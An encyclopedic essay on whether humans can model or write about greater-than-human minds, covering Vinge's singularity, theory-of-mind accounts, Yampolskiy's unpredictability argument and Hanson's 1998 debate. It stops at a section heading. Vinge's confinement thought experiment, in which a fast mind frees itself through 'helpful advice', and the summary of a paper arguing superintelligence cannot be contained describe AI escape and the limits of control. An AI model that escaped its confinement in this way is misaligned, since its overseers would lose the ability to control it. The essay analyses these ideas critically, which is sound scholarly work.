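# Can humans imagine or write about a mind greater than their own?

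## Where the question comes from and what it asks

A greater-than-human mind is one that outperforms every human at most kinds of thinking. Novelists have put such minds in stories since at least 1911, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists argue about how much a person could know about one. Because people understand each other largely by starting from their own minds, some conclude that we can reason about simpler minds but never about greater ones, and that no author can portray a greater mind convincingly. Others answer that human understanding is general enough to extend to any mind, or that certain principles apply to all minds, however capable.

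Science fiction writers faced the question as a practical problem. In the 1960s John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected a story by a young American writer, Vernor Vinge, about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. Vinge quoted the opening of the rejection letter in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001): "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

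Accounts of the anecdote vary a little. Vinge wrote there that the rejected story was "something similar" to a sequel he had planned for his earlier story "Bookworm, Run!". A blogger at Classics of Science Fiction says in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) that Vinge proposed the sequel itself. A 2005 web page, *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, has a livelier version of Campbell's reply: "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" Vinge's printed version is the safest to use because he received the letter.

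In 1962, as a high-school senior, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. In the plot, the device was tested on chimpanzees before the hero. His younger sister said the story sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the one he thought important. Campbell bought "Bookworm, Run!" and published it in *Analog* in 1966.

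Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a powerful computer. He takes in everything in the United States government's files through a connection that somebody should have cut. He escapes from the most secure base in the country and works out that Soviet spies are operating nearby on a scale the army had missed. Soldiers catch him largely by luck, after he runs out of range of his computer and his mind breaks down. The general in charge then argues against ever trying the device on a person, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Minutes later he learns that the Soviet Union has linked a dog to a computer and that one of its leaders plans to be next, and he realizes that his own side will have to try the device on a person too. The story ends there, at the point where continuing it would have required a human hero.

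Vinge took a practical moral from the letter: keep the superman offstage, or show him as a child or in disguise. The blogger at Classics of Science Fiction finds the verdict silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that writers can only describe what they have lived through. It does less against Campbell's point. A writer can describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, but a brilliant inference has to appear on the page or the writer has to skip it. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the name Vinge's Law to the claim that a character cannot be much smarter than its author.)

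### From a writer's problem to a claim about the future

Vinge came to think that the problem went beyond fiction. He wrote that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had carried him over an abyss. The reasoning is roughly that a novelist writing about the near future asks what people will invent and what they will do with it. Once technology produces a mind cleverer than ours, that mind does the inventing, and the novelist has to guess at choices no human could have made. Forecasters face the same problem. Vinge said in 2001 that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us, a remark quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*.

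Vernor Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the point where greater-than-human intelligence puts the future beyond our understanding in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, as he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003. He was comparing it to a black hole, which lets very little information out. In January 1983 he published the idea in *Omni*, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also reprints. He wrote that the creation of greater intelligences would carry the world far beyond our understanding, and that the prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers. He added that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. According to the Long Now Foundation, characters in stories he wrote between 1984 and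 1986 define the singularity in much the same way, as the point where extrapolation breaks down and the new models one would need are "beyond our intelligence".

The fullest statement is *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March of that year. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested that the first people to feel the effect were "hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier authors could place unknowable things millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now put them in the near future. Even an empire spread over the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to an age after humans.

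The wall describes what happened when writers tried to plan stories. It is decent evidence that the job is hard, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can know anything about what lies beyond it. Vinge himself made fairly specific predictions in the same paper. He expected the greater minds to communicate at bandwidths far above those of speech or writing, and he thought it an essential feature of their world that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. Yet in *Wired* in 1995 he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point" (quoted in Elon University's archive of forecasts). Whether this conflicts with his predictions depends on what "unknowable" covers. He put the claim more mildly in later interviews.

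### Greater in what way

In a 2025 essay for Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang traced the history of the idea of a mind greater than ours that is neither a god nor an angel. Western thinkers since at least Plato had ranked plants below animals, animals below humans, and humans below angels and God, and nothing moved up the scale. After Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, most people came to see evolution as a line of ascent, although Darwin stressed branching without a goal. Chiang thinks people could only then see humanity as a point on a line that continues beyond it. Darwin's half-cousin Francis Galton also suggested that mental ability is a measurable quantity. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder*, which critics generally count as the first novel about this kind of greater mind, followed in 1911.

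Chiang offers this as his own reading. It also calls for caution, because the line rests on a popular misreading of Darwin. Some cognitive scientists find a single notion of intelligence of little use and prefer narrower ones, such as attentional control. A mind might be far ahead of ours in one kind of thinking and behind in another. A definition based on superiority across most kinds of thinking at least avoids placing every mind on one scale.

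Vinge drew a different distinction that matters more for what follows. Weak superhumanity, in his terms, is a human-like mind that only runs faster. He introduced it while arguing that nobody could safely confine such a mind. In his example, you are the prisoner, locked in your house with limited communication with your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free.

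Strong superhumanity is a mind whose thinking is better in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he used an analogy. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected that it wouldn't, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might. He also thought that many people who speculate about greater minds assume the weak form without saying so, and that the strong form is a better guide to the future.

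A person with enough time could follow a weakly superhuman mind step by step, because each step is one that a human might take. The strongly superhuman mind is the difficult case, and Vinge's only argument for it at this point in the paper is the dog analogy. The analogy makes a difference in kind easy to understand, but it gives no independent reason to think that another such difference exists between us and a greater mind, which is what the two sides dispute.

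### Four tasks that the debate runs together

A person might try to do several things with a greater mind: imagine what it is like to be that mind, predict what it will do, understand its acts once someone has explained them, or portray it convincingly in a story. Campbell's letter is about portraying one. In a few sentences, the passage from Vinge's *Omni* piece moves from a world beyond our understanding to the failure of prediction, and then to what a writer needs to set a story more than a century ahead.

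The blogger at Classics of Science Fiction distinguishes imagining another mind's experience from describing that mind, again using the example of a dog, but this time with humans as the greater mind. The science journalist Ed Yong has written about the *umwelt* of many species, meaning the world as an animal's own senses present it. We may be unable to imagine being a dog, but we can still study and describe dogs, so not knowing what an experience is like doesn't imply that we can't describe it.

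Vinge illustrated understanding after the fact with a favourite pair of cases, which he gave in an interview published as Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge* (2012). If Mark Twain were brought into the twenty-first century and had our world explained to him, he would be up to speed in a day or two, but no explanation would mean anything to a goldfish. Twain could follow the explanation without having foreseen any of what he saw. Much of the later argument is about whether people who faced a greater mind would be in Twain's position or the goldfish's.

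"Bookworm, Run!" shows that a story can convince readers a character is formidably clever without helping them or the author predict what such a mind would work out. Norman, hiding on a roof, finds that many small details in his memory have combined to convince him that the one known Soviet agent in the district, apparently a slob and a bungler, must be part of something bigger. He goes to the man's apartment and finds a second spy, whom the army had never suspected. The reader accepts that Norman is clever because he turns out to be right. But Vinge never had to make the deduction, because he had put the spies there himself. The narration even likens Norman's insight to stories in which the hero seems to pull his hunches out of thin air.

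### How people understand minds at all

Whether people can do any of these tasks for a greater mind depends partly on how they do them for ordinary human minds. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people do this.

According to the simulation account, we understand others by applying our own mental processes to their situation. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward its modern form in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender soon after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a game of chess. To guess my opponent's next move, I imagine myself in her place. I take on her beliefs about the position and her aim of beating me, choose a move as I would choose my own, and attribute that decision to her. I don't need general knowledge about how people's minds work, because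 I use my own mind to reach the decision.

On the theory account, we need general knowledge of how minds work to understand others. We apply it much as a scientist infers hidden causes from what she can observe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* gives the example of a woman searching expectantly through her purse. An onlooker concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. The onlooker infers this from the rule that people do what they believe will get them what they want, without needing to imagine rummaging in the purse.

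The choice between the accounts matters because they fail in different places. If people predict others only by simulation, a weak chess player who imagines being in a master's place puts the master's aims into a weak player's decision-making and gets a weak player's move. A summary of the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for "adjustments for evident disparities", such as differences in skill. Such adjustments are manageable in modelling downward, which means forming expectations about a mind less capable than one's own. An adult can guess where a child will look for a hidden toy by leaving out what the child does not know. Modelling upward, towards a more capable mind, would mean adding ideas that the modeller does not have. The weak player can know that the master will find a better move and still be unable to work out what it is.

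Suppose instead that we rely on theory. The rule about beliefs and wants does not depend on how clever the person applying it is, so in principle anyone can apply it to a greater mind, provided that mind has something like beliefs and wants. But we can use the rule to form an expectation only after we have filled in the beliefs. The onlooker can do so for the woman with the purse because everybody knows what people keep in purses. A human may be unable to fill in what a greater mind believes about the best way to reach its goal.

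The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) also describes versions of the theory account that have different implications for this question. Jerry Fodor and others hold that our knowledge of minds sits in a specialised mental module, sealed off from most of our other knowledge. Such a module might work only for human minds, and learning about a stranger kind of mind would not improve it. Alison Gopnik and others hold that children build up their knowledge of minds from evidence and revise it as scientists revise a theory. If children can revise this knowledge, adults could perhaps continue to do so.

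The Mark Twain case suggests that prediction and explanation, two of the four tasks, are not symmetrical, because someone who explains an act can wait until it has happened and ask for the missing facts. Supporters of the theory account have usually also assumed that the two are symmetrical, since each requires a picture of the other's state of mind. That would mean we could not explain a mind that we could not predict.

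People may well use both methods. Josef Perner, a psychologist who argued against the simulation account in 1992, has since defended a hybrid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people do use both, they might be unable to simulate a greater mind but still be able to apply general rules to it. We would then expect them to make reasonable guesses about what such a mind wants, but poor ones about how it will get it.

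## The case that a mind above our own cannot be modelled

Sceptics give four arguments that nobody could model a greater-than-human mind. The arguments are based on how we imagine other people, what animals understand of us, what predicting a cleverer mind would require, and whether some concepts are beyond the human brain. Writers often combine two or three of them, which makes it hard to see that some are stronger than others.

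### Why subtracting looks easier than adding

The subtraction argument starts from the simulation account, on which we predict other minds by using our own as a model. I can predict a child or a weak chess player by leaving some of my abilities unused, but to predict a mind with a capacity I lack, I would have to use an ability I don't have. The sceptic concludes that we can model lesser minds but not greater ones, however hard we try.

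Vinge offered an extreme case in the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He was sure that he understood the zygote he grew from as well as it ever understood itself, and he bet that it didn't understand him very well. The example illustrates the asymmetry well but not subtraction, because a zygote has no mind to simulate. Vinge understood his through embryologists' research rather than by subtracting from himself.

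Subtraction is also hard to apply to creatures that do have minds. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought he could not imagine what it is like to perceive the world by sonar by adding to his own experience, taking parts of it away, or combining the two. Subtraction works when the other mind resembles ours but knows less or thinks less far ahead. That describes children and weak chess players well enough, but not most animals.

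The claim that we cannot add anything is too strong as well. I can suppose that a burglar knows a safe's combination that I don't know, and predict that he will open the safe. I can also add time to think, so the argument hardly applies to a weakly superhuman mind. But I can't add a step of reasoning that would never occur to me however long I thought, and strong superhumanity presumably involves such steps.

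If the theory account is right instead, the argument loses its first premise. A psychologist with an ordinary memory can predict that a man with an extraordinary one will recite two hundred digits without a mistake, even though she could never do it herself. She can also predict every digit, but only because she is holding the list. When a greater mind solves a problem that no human has solved, nobody has the answer in advance, so a psychologist could predict only that the mind would succeed.

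A sceptic could appeal to Fodor's sealed module, but that would limit our understanding of strange minds in general, so an octopus's mind might be as hard for us to understand as a greater one.

The subtraction argument does show that nobody can produce a strongly superhuman mind's reasoning by imagination alone. This is a problem for a novelist who has to write out the reasoning, and for a forecaster who wants to predict the mind's next move. But the argument doesn't show that we couldn't follow the reasoning once we had it. Many people can follow a proof line by line even though they would never have found it themselves.

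### The goldfish and the chimpanzee

Vinge relied mainly on an analogy with animals. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview in which he called the future "completely unknowable", he said the closest comparison was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. His 1993 paper gives a fuller version, arguing that animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after a greater mind appeared.

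Vinge used the goldfish analogy again in a 2008 interview with the technologist David Orban. In the transcript, which Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge also says he is more convinced than most people that we can't see past the arrival of greater minds.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a goldfish cannot follow human affairs, and no explanation would help it. The second is that a greater mind would be to us roughly what we are to a goldfish. If both are true, we could not follow a greater mind's affairs, even with an explanation. Nobody disputes the first premise, but the second needs support. The speed-up in Vinge's 1993 paper doesn't provide it, because Vinge defines a mind that merely runs faster as only weakly superhuman. The only remaining support is the series from goldfish to dog to chimpanzee to human, extended by one more step.

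Nobody can explain much to the animals in the series that fail to understand us. A goldfish can't take in any explanation of the stock market. A chimpanzee can learn a good deal by watching people, but nobody can tell it what a mortgage is. Humans can take in explanations, ask questions about them and come back to them the next day. If we failed to understand a greater mind, it would be for a different reason, perhaps because the explanation was too long or had too many parts to hold in mind at once. The series contains no case of that kind, so we can't use it to judge how likely such a failure is.

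Differences between people would give a sceptic a better argument than comparisons with animals. Many adults never manage to follow a graduate mathematics textbook, although they speak the same language as its author. They may have reached a ceiling, or they may have lacked ten years of preparation and any wish to acquire it. The example doesn't show which, but it does involve the kind of failure that the sceptic's argument is about.

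The choice of animal also affects the conclusion. A chimpanzee knows which of its keepers is angry and where they keep the fruit. A dog learns that the lead means a walk and that a suitcase means somebody is going away. It is usually right, though it has no idea what a holiday is. If a greater mind were as far above us as we are above dogs, we would understand very little of what it was doing, but we might predict much of the behaviour that regularly affected us.

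Vinge had a reasonable answer to this. He told Orban that even Paleolithic humans must have looked "preternaturally adaptable" to the local animals. Natural selection can adapt one animal to hunt another, but it takes far longer than a band of humans needs to think of a new hunting method. The dog's predictions depend on its owner's habits. If a greater mind kept changing its methods, we would not have time to learn them.

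In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument from the website Arbital. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated everything that people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both were the same species. This is better evidence than the goldfish because it concerns people with brains like ours. It supports pessimism about prediction but counts against pessimism about understanding, since a bright person from the tenth century could presumably learn about the twentieth, as Mark Twain could learn about the twenty-first.

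Vinge's later wording fits this evidence better than his earlier wording. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message of September 1998, he claimed only that greater minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In the outline of a lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he used the phrase "intrinsically less knowable/predictable". An analogy with animals can make those claims plausible, but it is not enough to support "completely unknowable".

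The roboticist Hans Moravec made a different objection when he met Vinge at the 1982 conference. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He thought people who grew cleverer along with the machines would find the change smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge accepted that these amplified people would understand what was going on. But by the end of the curve Moravec would be one of the greater minds himself, and people who had not been amplified would still not understand what he was doing. A smooth path also doesn't let anyone at its start see to the end, as in Vinge's example of the zygote, whose path was smooth too.

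### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy claims something stronger than an analogy: a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He then argues by contradiction that greater minds have this property:

1. Suppose that unpredictability is false, so that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a greater mind.
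2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the greater mind.
3. Then that person is as smart as the greater mind.
4. But a greater mind is, by definition, smarter than any person, which contradicts line 3.
5. So the supposition in line 1 is false, and nobody can make such predictions.

Line 2 is nearly right. If I know what a chess master will play, I can play it myself, provided I find out in time and have the same position. The proof goes wrong at line 3, because two minds can make the same decisions without being equally intelligent.

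Suppose, for instance, that a woman works for a year and correctly predicts what a machine will decide in one second. If speed is part of intelligence, she is not as smart as the machine, and line 3 is false. If speed is not part of intelligence, line 3 may be true, but then a weakly superhuman mind is no smarter than a human, and Yampolskiy's proof doesn't apply to it.

A more serious objection to the proof is that a patient clerk with a copy of the machine's program, its inputs and enough paper could work through the instructions by hand. He would predict every decision correctly and might understand none of them. This would take absurdly long for any interesting machine, but the proof includes no time limit.

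Line 3 also generalises from particular decisions to intelligence as a whole. A child who knows her multiplication tables can predict a greater mind's answer to seven times eight, assuming it wants to answer correctly, but this makes her its equal only at multiplication tables. People can also predict a decision without being able to solve the problem behind it. If a greater mind announces its plans and has always kept to them, anyone who can read the announcement can predict what it will do next.

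Yampolskiy could reply that he only denies that we can precisely and consistently predict all of a greater mind's decisions. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it is modest, because people can't predict their spouse's every decision either, even though spouses are usually of comparable intelligence. He says that unpredictability does not rule out doing better than random guessing. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world run by machines smarter than us, and who suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

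The proof is still partly sound. When a decision consists in finding a better answer than any human can find, predicting the decision means finding that answer too. Someone who could always predict a chess program's winning moves, at the board and unaided, would not lose to it. Yampolskiy gives two examples of this kind, the chess computer Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's system for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their developers could predict that each system would try to win, but not what it would decide at each turn. So the proof works for decisions in which the machine outperforms humans, if the predictor has to solve the same problem with no extra time or help.

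He also offers a rule of thumb that the predictor's surprise will be proportional to the difference in intelligence. His own paper includes a reason to doubt this, again from Arbital. A machine could be less competent than a person overall and still search a part of a problem that people handle badly. Its strategies might then be unpredictable to us, so unpredictability is weak evidence of intelligence.

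### The halting problem

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues considered whether any procedure could guarantee that a greater-than-human machine will not harm people. Such a procedure would first have to predict whether the machine's next run will be harmful. They used an established theorem about computer programs to argue that no procedure can make this prediction in general.

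The theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to determine, from a description of any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general method gives the right answer in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues then used reduction, a standard technique, to show that anyone who could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

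Suppose we had a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether running it will harm humans. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then harms humans. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world, so the new program does harm only if T halts. If the checker reports harm, then T halts on I, and if it reports no harm, T runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

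For example, suppose T checks each even number above two and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether the combined program ever hurts anybody then depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

To apply the result to greater minds, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a machine with such a mind could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and would have at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no control procedure could stop every harmful run and allow all the others.

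The mathematics is correct, but it has very little to do with intelligence, since the program in the reduction is not clever. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, if we ignore the limits of its memory, as the theorem does, and so can a person. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". By the same reasoning, no general procedure could decide whether a person following arbitrary instructions will end up hurting someone, yet we don't usually infer from this that people are unknowable to each other. No greater mind that runs as a program could solve the halting problem either.

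Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty more plainly with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a very simple machine that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can. One five-state machine, the record holder when they wrote, takes 47,176,870 steps to write 4,098 symbols. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is a busy beaver. They think it reasonable to assume that a greater mind would be harder still to check, because it would be so much more complicated. But a five-state machine isn't a mind, so if predicting such machines is already this hard, intelligence can't be the source of the difficulty.

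Another limitation is that the theorem is about arbitrary programs. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker does. Yet programmers write password checkers and know what they do, because they designed those particular programs to be easy to understand. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, as they do for train scheduling. They think that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not accept such restrictions. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about engineering that doesn't follow from the halting problem.

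Two further points weaken the result even as a claim about control. First, a guard could block every run that it can't prove harmless. The theorem implies that such a guard would sometimes block a harmless run, but it would never let a harmful one through. Second, a mind that acts in the world has to stop calculating at some point, and a deadline changes the problem. Although there is no general method for finding out whether a program will ever stop, running it in isolation and counting its steps shows whether it stops within a billion.

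Even when nobody can predict the details of a process without running it, a rougher prediction may be possible. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who built simplified models of such physical processes that reproduced the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small-scale details. People predict each other at about that level of detail. I can predict that my neighbour will go to work on Monday without knowing which foot she will step out with first.

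### Bats and closed concepts

The remaining argument is that parts of a greater mind might be permanently inaccessible to us. It has two versions, one about experience and one about concepts, and each casts doubt on our ability to do a different task.

Nagel's bat argument is about experience. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and no human sense works like that. Nagel tried imagining that he had webbing on his arms, saw badly, caught insects in his mouth and spent the day hanging upside down in an attic. As far as he could imagine this, it told him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat behaves, but he wanted to know what it is like for a bat. We can say in general terms that bats perceive in three dimensions and feel some version of fear and hunger, but Nagel thought we could not conceive of the specific character of those experiences.

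This is a strong case against imagining what it is like to be a very different mind, whether or not that mind is greater than ours. Bats are not cleverer than we are, and Nagel said that the same problem exists between two people. The experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was not accessible to him, and he presumed that his own was not accessible to that person. He also pictured intelligent Martians trying and failing to conceive of what it is like to be human. On his view, the difficulty depends on how different the other mind is from one's own, so a human mind that ran a thousand times faster might be easier to imagine than a bat's. A machine could also outperform every human and have no experience for us to imagine.

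Nagel's argument mostly does not apply to the other tasks. He saw no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning about bat neurophysiology, and thought that Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. He also doubted that conscious experience implies anything about an organism's behavior. Someone can accept his whole argument and still predict where a bat will fly, or follow an explanation of how it catches a moth. The argument is a problem for novelists only when they write from the bat's point of view.

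The version about concepts is more worrying. Nagel pointed out that transfinite numbers, the different sizes of infinity that Georg Cantor described in the nineteenth century, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Cantor discovered them. So there can be facts for which people lack the concepts. There might also be facts that humans could never grasp, even if the species lasted forever, because our minds cannot form the necessary concepts.

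The philosopher Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and we may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn's main candidate for something closed to humans was whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He argued that we could look for it only by introspection or by observing the brain, and that neither could reveal it. He called the bond between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism*). Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list him with Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel as pessimists who argue for closure, and describe them as sobered by humanity's humble origins.

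If a greater mind acted for reasons that involved a closed concept, no explanation could make those reasons clear to us. We would be in the goldfish's position rather than Mark Twain's, though closure would explain what was stopping us, which the goldfish analogy does not. Closure is less of a threat to prediction than to understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could predict its effects quite reliably. Similarly, we might learn what a greater mind always does in certain circumstances without ever understanding why.

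Our long failure to explain consciousness is weak evidence that some concepts are closed to us, because a problem that is merely very hard would look the same. Nobody before Cantor had the concept of a transfinite number, yet it was open to us all along. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition and not a proper argument, as McGinn himself acknowledges, and that it fits badly with intellectual history. A sceptic about greater minds must also assume that such a mind would often use the concepts closed to us. Nobody could give an example of such a concept, since doing so would show that it was open, but without examples the assumption is only a possibility.

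Closure need not follow a ranking of minds from lower to higher either. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor summed up McGinn's position. He wrote that we are either not smart enough for the mind-body problem or "smart in the wrong way", and added that these may come to the same thing. The difference matters for the present question because, if we are smart in the wrong way, a mind that could solve the problem need not be greater than ours in general, and a mind that was greater in general might have blind spots of its own. By Nagel's reasoning, it might be unable to understand what it is like to be a human being.

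## The case that human understanding has no such ceiling

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the singularity, and 13 did. Vinge noted that they most often criticized his claim that greater minds would be unknowable. Until then, people had mostly told him that no machine would ever match a human mind. Vinge replied to each commenter, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to extend human abilities through technology. Hanson published the exchange as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

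### What the goldfish lacks

Hanson's own comment attacked the goldfish analogy. The analogy works only if minds can be ranked on a single scale and none can understand a mind well above it. Hanson thought the sciences of mind had already shown that intelligence is more varied than that. He argued that how well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. A goldfish apparently can't think abstractly, so it would understand a slightly cleverer goldfish no better than it understands us. Its failure therefore has little to do with how much more intelligent we are.

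Hanson thought the important break came when our ancestors acquired general language. Animals have impressive specific skills, but they can barely abstract from their experience or pass it on. A honeybee's dance can tell other bees where the food is, but not that it may run out next week. Theories of language, logic and computation also distinguish sharply between restricted systems like the dance and general ones, which can express a huge range of claims. People have a general system, and a greater mind would have one too.

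This is a good answer to the series from goldfish to chimpanzee to human, because it gives a reason to expect the next step to differ from the earlier ones. It doesn't rule out a further break beyond language. No animal before language could have named what it was missing, and we might be in the same position. Hanson allowed that the best understanding of new minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or have them explained. He pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers in a few years. But any concepts people can't form would be missing from our record of successes, so we can't use that record to tell whether there are any.

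He also used "understand" generously. He wrote that even some really stupid programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail, and that a program called CYC needed less detail than most. CYC's developers had spent years writing out common-sense knowledge as logical statements. CYC could store the statement that a mortgage is a loan and draw conclusions from it, but most people would expect more of someone who claimed to understand mortgages.

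Earlier that summer, in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), Hanson had written that a science of minds would let us imagine a "zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths and weaknesses, and work out when somebody would be able to build each one and would want to. Nobody could trace all the ways these minds might interact, so our predictions would gradually grow vaguer, as predictions usually do. He thought that believers in incomprehensible minds were committed to a much stronger claim, that the world would start producing minds we can't imagine before it had built many of those we can, and that the unimaginable ones would be the ones that mattered.

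Neither side could settle the disagreement. Hanson admitted he had been "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation. He believed enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

### Understanding divided among many people

The phrase "enough people" matters to Hanson's argument. He accepted that one person may be able to handle only so much complexity, but denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit, because groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, mentioned the Boeing 747, which reportedly no one person fully understands. The people who know the wings can ask the people who know the engines, and together they can predict how the aircraft will behave in a crosswind and find out why a part failed.

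An airliner can be understood this way because its designers divided it into parts that separate teams could work on. A greater mind's ideas might not divide so easily. If having an idea means seeing all at once how a hundred things relate to each other, a hundred people who each know one of those things don't have the idea. They can sometimes grasp it by inventing a notation or diagram that lets one person see the whole, but a suitable one may not exist.

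A thousand specialists might jointly explain a greater mind's decision, or even predict it. Sharing the work helps less with a novel, because each reader has to be able to make sense of it alone.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology and another of the commenters, objected on practical grounds to the word "unknowable". He said that many discussions ended with the claim that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, which stopped inquiry in the same way as a believer's "It is the Will of God". Hanson repeated the complaint, added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that world, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also called the idea a mental block in his comment.

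The complaint doesn't refute Vinge, because a claim can discourage inquiry and still be true. But we can't find out how far our understanding reaches without trying to extend it, so someone who declares the subject closed will never learn whether he was wrong. People can also avoid the subject without thinking it unknowable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that, given our current ignorance, there was relatively little worth saying about it. He asked whether any pre-1950 forecast about the twenty-first century doesn't now seem mostly quaint.

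Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in some general way, though perhaps slowly. Instead, he defended the milder claim that progress under greater minds would be "qualitatively less understandable", which he called still very credible. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, although he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

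Vinge described one kind of greater mind that would fit Hanson's view. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it. In a greater mind, too, the part that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, while an enormous non-conscious organisation beneath it sorts and compares information. Vinge thought such a mind would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition", and that we could imagine it fairly easily.

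If he was right, we could imagine a greater mind and still be unable to follow any of its reasoning. We might understand its wishes as well as we understand a friend's. But a friend often can't say where a hunch came from, and this mind's best ideas would all be hunches, drawn from more information than anyone could examine.

Vinge answered that he, like the fans, enjoyed speculating about greater minds. He added that if such minds arrived gradually, it would be "a matter of life and death" for people to speculate about them.

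Hanson was mostly satisfied. In a message of 7 September he found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and granted that higher technologies might make possible styles of thinking radically different from ours. He thought the real dispute was now about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that we would find it very hard to envision our descendants after a billion years of improving technology, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first greater minds.

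Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that faster processors make progress faster. He doubted this because human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. The pace of progress also matters for understanding. People could study one new kind of mind before the next arrived if they appeared decades apart, but the ability to understand them eventually would be of little use if they appeared within weeks of each other.

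### Deutsch and universality

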